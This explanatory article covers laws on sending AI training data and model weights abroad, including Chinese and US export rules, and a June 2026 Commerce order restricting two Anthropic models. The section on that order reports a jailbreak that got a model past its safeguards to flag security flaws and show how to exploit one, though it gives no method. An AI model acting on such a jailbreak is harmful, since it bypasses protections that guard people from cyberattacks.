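Suppose a foreign carmaker wants to improve its driver-assistance model with recordings from customers in China. It needs a lawful basis for using the recordings, which usually means consent, because Chinese law has no general equivalent of the "legitimate interests" basis that many European companies rely on. Sensitive data, such as a person's movements, require separate consent. To train the model abroad, the company must also tell customers who will receive their data, assess the risks and follow the appropriate export route. If consent is its legal basis, it must get separate consent to the export. Letting an engineer abroad view recordings stored in China also counts as an export.

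The CAC's filing guide also counts a foreign company's collection of data directly from people in China as a transfer. This is stricter than the EDPB's reading of European law, under which such collection is not a transfer.

For a carmaker, the recordings may also be important data. China's rules for the car industry count video of the area outside the vehicle as important data if it shows faces or number plates, along with personal data on more than 100,000 people. The company then needs a security assessment before sending this data abroad, and the CAC can refuse the transfer.

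An alternative is to train in China, but this can conflict with American controls on AI chips. Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let Tesla send its training video abroad and the US government would not let Tesla train in China. Tesla used public videos of Chinese streets instead.

A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must also use training data from lawful sources and get consent for personal data where the law requires it. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. Foreign laboratories mostly avoid these rules by not offering their chatbots in China.

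### Chinese limits on exporting models

China has a separate list of technologies that companies may not export without a licence. In 2020 the government added technology that recommends content by analysing users' data, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok's algorithm to an American buyer. The list also includes some speech and language technology. The list has not stopped Chinese laboratories from publishing the weights of their best models for anyone to download.

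This could change. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A restriction would affect only future releases, because nobody can recall weights that people abroad have already copied.

### Other ways of controlling transfers

Several other countries have adopted quite different designs.

| Place or scheme | How it works | Status |
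|---|---|---|
| India | Data may go anywhere the government has not restricted; it can also order large companies to keep certain data in India | Final rules published in November 2025; main duties start in May 2027 |
| Vietnam | The company files an impact assessment with the Ministry of Public Security within 60 days of the first transfer | Current law in force since January 2026 |
| Russia | The company must first record Russians' personal data in a database in Russia, and notify the regulator before sending a copy abroad | In force since 2015; tightened in July 2025 |
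| Gulf "data embassies" | Foreign data in a local data centre stay under the law of their home country | Bahraini law since 2018; Saudi draft published in April 2025 |
| Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules | An approved body certifies that a company follows a shared set of privacy rules | Certificates available since June 2025 |

A company that wants to fine-tune a model in Singapore on Vietnamese customers' letters can start before it files anything, although the ministry can later order it to stop. If the letters come from Russian customers, the company must record the originals in Russia before sending a copy to Singapore. A foreign chatbot that saves Russian users' details directly to its servers abroad therefore breaks the rule. India's approach places little burden on companies until the government names a restricted country, but it makes long-term planning harder because a new restriction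 could cut off an AI service that Indian companies already depend on.

Data embassies suit Gulf states that want to rent out computing power to foreign governments and companies. They could settle which country's courts may demand the data, but the host country still controls the building. A customer that does not trust the host country should therefore also keep the decryption keys in its own country.

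The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules, whose members include the United States, Japan and Singapore, do not override any country's law. A certificate can show that a company has reasonable privacy practices, but it does not satisfy the GDPR or replace a Chinese security assessment.

### What data localisation costs

In *How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally* (2021), Nigel Cory and Luke Dascoli counted 62 countries with data localisation rules, up from 35 four years earlier. They estimated that a one-point rise on their restrictiveness scale cuts a country's trade by 7% and its productivity by 2.9% over five years. Their employer, the think tank ITIF, campaigns for open data flows and receives money from technology companies. Countries with strict data rules also tend to restrict business in other ways, so the effect of the data rules is hard to isolate.

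A 2025 study by the OECD and the World Trade Organization modelled several sets of rules. If every country fully restricted data flows, world output would fall by about 5%. If no country regulated them at all, it would fall by about 1%, because people would trust online services less. Open flows with safeguards produced the best results. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, particularly about how much people value privacy, but they suggest that the economic benefits of a moderate rule can outweigh its costs.

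### Whether localisation makes data safer

Keeping data inside a country can protect it from foreign court orders and from staff abroad. It also puts the data within easier reach of that country's police and intelligence services, which may be part of the purpose. It does little to stop hackers, who can attack a server from anywhere.

Localisation can weaken a company's defences. Peter Swire and DeBrae Kennedy-Mayo compared localisation with a widely used international security standard and concluded that it would interfere with 13 of the standard's 14 groups of controls. For example, a company may be unable to combine its login records from different countries, so it could miss an intruder who uses the same stolen password in all of them. Their conclusion rests on legal and technical analysis rather than a count of breaches, and the effect would be smaller under a law that requires a local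 copy but lets another go abroad.

A week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine changed its rules to let government data move to foreign clouds. An early Russian missile strike hit a government data centre. Under the old rules, which were meant to protect the data by keeping it in Ukraine, the strike could have destroyed the only copies.

Localisation does not necessarily make a country less dependent on foreign technology, because a foreign company may build the local data centres. Lee (2026), in *China's Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia*, argues that developing countries in the region may find Chinese offers difficult to resist, even when American technology is more advanced. A government could keep its citizens' prompts inside the country and still rely on a foreign company to run the machines that process them.

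Requiring local processing also makes an AI model's weights harder to secure. If 20 countries each require a model to answer their citizens' prompts on local servers, the developer needs at least 20 copies of the weights, and a thief can target the worst-protected site. A rule that requires only local storage avoids this, since the developer can keep the chat logs in each country and run the model in one well-guarded place. But then every prompt has to leave the country before the model can answer it.

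## United States export controls on model weights and model access

An American developer that copies its weights to a server in Singapore has exported them, even if it owns the server and lets nobody else log in. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces, determine whether it needs a licence first. BIS keeps a list of items with both military and civilian uses, and each entry has a classification number that determines which destinations require a licence. Anything not on the list can usually be exported without a licence, unless it is going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted customer, or is intended for a forbidden use such as building missiles.

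### Weights, code and foreign employees

The regulations cover software and "technology" as well as goods. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Emailing that information abroad or carrying it abroad on a laptop is an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release to an engineer from Iran who has since become a Canadian citizen is therefore treated as an export to Canada. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons.

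Deemed exports do not include object code, the form of a program that computers run and people cannot easily read. Weights resemble object code, since a person learns almost nothing by reading them. But when BIS added weights to its control list in 2025, it classified them as technology. It also wrote an exception for certain foreign employees, which would have been unnecessary if the deemed-export rule did not apply to weights.

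The regulations don't apply to technology or software that its owner has published, meaning that anyone can obtain it and pass it on. Meta could therefore post the weights of its later Llama models for anyone to download, including people in China, without a licence. Giving a model only to approved researchers, as Meta did with the first LLaMA, doesn't count as publication.

### The exemption for encrypted transfers

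Under section 734.18 of the regulations, sending, carrying or storing technology or software is not an export if it meets four conditions.

1. It is unclassified.
2. It stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party gets the means to decrypt it. Each side may handle it unencrypted within its own secure network, as long as that network lies within one country.
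3. The encryption complies with the US government standard FIPS 140-2 or its successor, and the key management follows NIST's guidance. Other methods qualify if they are at least as effective.
4. The sender does not intentionally store it in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Iran. Data that merely pass through such a country on the internet do not count as stored there.

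Envelope encryption can meet the second condition, but TLS alone often cannot because the connection may end at another company's gateway. A developer that stores encrypted weights with a foreign cloud company loses the exemption if that company holds the key.

The third condition may lag behind cryptographic research. A company can meet it by using the elliptic curve P-256, which some cryptographers now suspect is weak, as long as the government standard accepts that curve.

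The encryption exemption does not let a company avoid licensing by sending encrypted weights first and the key later. If the recipient would need a licence to receive the weights, the sender needs a comparable licence to send the key, provided the sender knows what the key will unlock. The exemption also has no provision for running a model. A developer that decrypts weights inside a confidential virtual machine in Singapore has probably exported them, even though the host cannot read the machine's memory.

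### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration put model weights on the control list for the first time. The AI Diffusion Rule created classification 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS used training compute as a rough measure of a model's abilities. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the threshold was about double what developers had used to train the most advanced models of the time.

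A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight for every token of training text. For a model with a trillion weights and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

This model would have fallen just short of the threshold, and training it on two trillion more tokens would have put it over. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those weights add to the total. Two weight files of the same size could therefore have fallen on opposite sides of the threshold.

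Open models were exempt. The practical reason, Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain a model after its developer has published it. A closed model built from an open one was controlled only if the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. Fine-tuning a trillion-weight open model on the hospital's 100,000 letters, or about 125 million tokens, would take some 7.5 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a thirty-thousandth of the 2.5 × 10²⁵ threshold.

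The rule also excluded any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open model, so the effective threshold would have risen as open models improved.

Every export of a controlled model needed a licence unless an exception applied. The main exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. They could receive the weights anywhere outside China and other embargoed countries, but only if the building that stored them met BIS's requirements for general security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting. Most companies that had to apply for a licence could expect a refusal.

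BIS also claimed control over closed models that foreign companies trained abroad on advanced chips subject to American rules. It already enforces similar claims over physical goods. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* describes a penalty of about $36 million against the German company Bosch in June 2026. Bosch's German subsidiaries had used American-derived equipment to make sensors and software that reached Huawei, and had not obtained US licences.

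### How the rule ended

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and that it had told its staff not to enforce it. The security requirements for storing weights abroad were due to start in January 2026, so no company had to meet them.

Commerce announced in a press release that it planned to repeal the Diffusion Rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in force, because a press release cannot repeal a regulation. GAO also found that the policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. Commerce replied that it had only announced the start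 of a longer process. GAO accepted this for the planned repeal but not for the instruction to staff not to enforce the rule, because that instruction was not provisional.

BIS formally removed 4E091 on November 19, 2026. This changed little in practice, because the government had promised 18 months earlier not to enforce the licensing rule. Some other parts of the Diffusion Rule survived, including an exception for manufacturing chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

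### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

In June 2026, while 4E091 was still in the regulations, Commerce used a different power to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had just released. Fable 5 was open to the public, and Mythos 5 was a more restricted version.

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Reddie reports that a researcher at Amazon found one in Fable 5 and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

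At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that day.

The shutdown affected many people whom the US government had no reason to suspect. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, had developers in Canada who could no longer work with Fable, and it sued the US government on June 23.

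On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relaxed the order in a letter obtained by Axios (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

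Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the return of both the next day. The law firm Steptoe reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for weaknesses in its own security, work with the government on later releases and tell it when people misused the models. Commerce's AI laboratory, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had also tested a new safety filter for Fable.

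Legion then dropped its lawsuit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. No court decided whether the order was lawful.

### What the jailbreak could do

The two sides disagreed sharply about how dangerous the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described it as a narrow technique that essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

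Steptoe's summary falls between these accounts. It says the jailbroken model flagged security flaws and showed how to exploit one of them. The government published no technical evidence, so outsiders could not tell whether Fable was more dangerous than competing models that stayed online.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risks, not on a phone call. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns, according to S&P Global (2026).

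### Whether using a model is an export

BIS often tells a company in a private letter that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has regularly used such letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular customers in China. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

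Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence if an item could reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the concern about foreign intelligence services has a factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but knows of no precedent for using that concern to restrict people from every country.

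Another problem is that Anthropic's customers never received the weights. They sent prompts to Anthropic's servers and got answers back. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software on a remote server was not an export, as long as they could not download it or obtain its source code or other controlled technology. All three opinions were still on BIS's website when it wrote to Anthropic.

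Commerce could respond that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by distilling its outputs. According to the Harvard essay, this argument is unconvincing because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though people can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it. BIS also said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

Rozenshtein suggests a theory that fits some cases better. A model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it gives a foreign user information needed to build a controlled cyberattack tool. This could justify blocking such answers, but to justify blocking all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate them from harmless ones. The letter also restricted the models without identifying any controlled items they would help someone build.

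The order had a much stronger legal basis as applied to Anthropic employees who worked directly with the weights, because giving them the files is probably a release of technology. As applied to ordinary customers, the order contradicted BIS's published position, and the government would have had difficulty defending it if Legion had continued.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned the order's legal basis in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Representative Sam Liccardo's office. They asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process that the law sets out for emerging technologies. Kessler later acknowledged that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, but said that this kind of order did not require formal review.

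Congress could settle the question of remote use by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items covered by the export regulations. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. If the bill became law, BIS would still have to decide which models to control, since none has an entry on the control list.

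### The November 2026 rule on data centres

The rule that removed 4E091 also restricts remote use of the chips that train and run AI models. American rules already required a licence to ship advanced chips to Chinese companies, wherever those companies operated. But a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre, because BIS did not treat renting computing power as an export.

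The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls these chips "SI semiconductors". Under the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, US government documents now use "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence". The chips are the same ones earlier rules covered.

Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS will decide each application individually.

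The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. For the Diffusion Rule, BIS had equated 790 million with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, so the new threshold corresponds to:

12 million ÷ (790 million ÷ 50,000) ≈ 760 GPUs

If each GPU performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 760 of them would need over ten years to reach the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese laboratory could not train a leading model in a reasonable time below the limit, though it could fine-tune such a model or run it for many customers.

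Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which prevents a company from splitting a large training run between several small sites. A company might still rent from unconnected data centres to answer prompts, because copies of a model can run independently.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or videos on social media. BIS does not consider them the same kind of threat. But the same chips can run a recommender or train a language model, so data centres will have to find out what their customers use them for.

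A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on Chinese customers above the threshold after its chips have arrived. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days (by February 17, 2027) or risk losing access to future chips. The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with US headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files certain reports.

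BIS did this by controlling the chips according to how their owner will use them, without declaring that remote use is an export. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that this narrows the bureau's earlier position but does not entirely overturn it. The rule appears to leave a domestic gap, because renting chips in Virginia to a Chinese company involves no export of chips.

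### What restricts weights today

Since November 19, no entry on the control list has covered model weights as such. The table shows how this affects an American company that has an ordinary closed model and has not received a letter from BIS.

| What the company does | Is it an export? | Does it need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies readable weights to its own server in Ireland | Yes | Usually not |
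| Stores an encrypted copy in Ireland and keeps the key, meeting all four conditions | No | No |
| Gives the weights to a French engineer in California | Yes, if weights count as technology | Usually not |
| Sends the weights privately to Zhipu, which is on the Entity List | Yes | Yes |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | No; the regulations no longer apply | No |
| Lets a customer in Singapore send prompts | Not under BIS's published opinions | No |

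As the fourth and fifth rows show, the company needs permission to send its weights to Zhipu, but not to publish them on a website where Zhipu can download them.

Exporters also need licences for embargoed countries and for certain military, intelligence and weapons uses. If a company fine-tunes a model on controlled information, such as unpublished jet-engine manuals, and the model can reproduce it, sending the weights abroad may also export the technology that the information describes. Showing a foreign employee an answer that repeats the information may also export that technology.

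Another letter is still possible. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress that BIS could restrict the spread of a developer's models if the developer did not follow the process in a June 2026 executive order. Under that order, developers can voluntarily let the government examine a model up to 30 days before its release. After the letter to Anthropic, a developer may reasonably doubt how voluntary this is. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and said this should not become the normal way to release models.

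### Whether weights should need a licence

Export controls suit weights better than access. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit because they are the technology itself. A government can cut off access to a hosted model after discovering a danger, as it did with Fable, but it cannot recall weights that a foreign company has already copied. Few companies send the weights of their best models abroad, so a licensing rule for weights would also affect far fewer people than the June order did.

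A licence can require the recipient to protect the weights, as the Diffusion Rule would have done. Such a requirement would be useful because most of the security measures developers now take are voluntary. But export law applies only to exports, so a developer could have stored the same weights on a poorly protected server in California without breaking the Diffusion Rule, even though foreign intelligence services would have had strong reason to target that server.

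Export controls on model weights do not stop theft or distillation, which does not require the weights. They also do not stop foreign laboratories from training and publishing strong models. The best open models are only some months behind the best closed ones, so a control on American weights would probably delay other countries by months rather than years.

A delay of that length can still be useful if a model is unusually good at finding security flaws. The official who spoke to Axios in June said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps within weeks. The case for delay is weaker for a model that is only better at writing or coding, because competing models will soon match it and there are no comparable weaknesses to fix in the meantime.

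Rozenshtein warns that controlling weights could shut out some of the foreign researchers best able to fix a dangerous model and make it harder for American laboratories to recruit abroad. The Diffusion Rule largely avoided this by exempting permanent employees of American and allied companies. A new rule could do the same, though laboratories would still have to guard against spies among their staff.

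Restricting access by nationality is harder to defend. The companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude had bought access through resellers with thousands of accounts, and a determined state could pay an American to type its prompts. The June order blocked Legion's Canadian programmers, but it would have been much less reliable at stopping a foreign spy. Reddie adds that controls on use require private companies to monitor customers and judge their intentions, which gives the companies a good deal of power over who can use an important technology.

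If the government wants to control some models, it could publish a rule that applies to every developer. Mayer Brown points to 0Y521, an existing category that BIS can use to control a new technology while it works out a permanent classification. A published threshold based on tested abilities, such as how well a model can break into computer systems, would be more relevant than a count of training operations, though harder to measure. It would also let a company find out before a launch whether it needed a licence. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Kessler expects more rules on releasing advanced models, but he told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".
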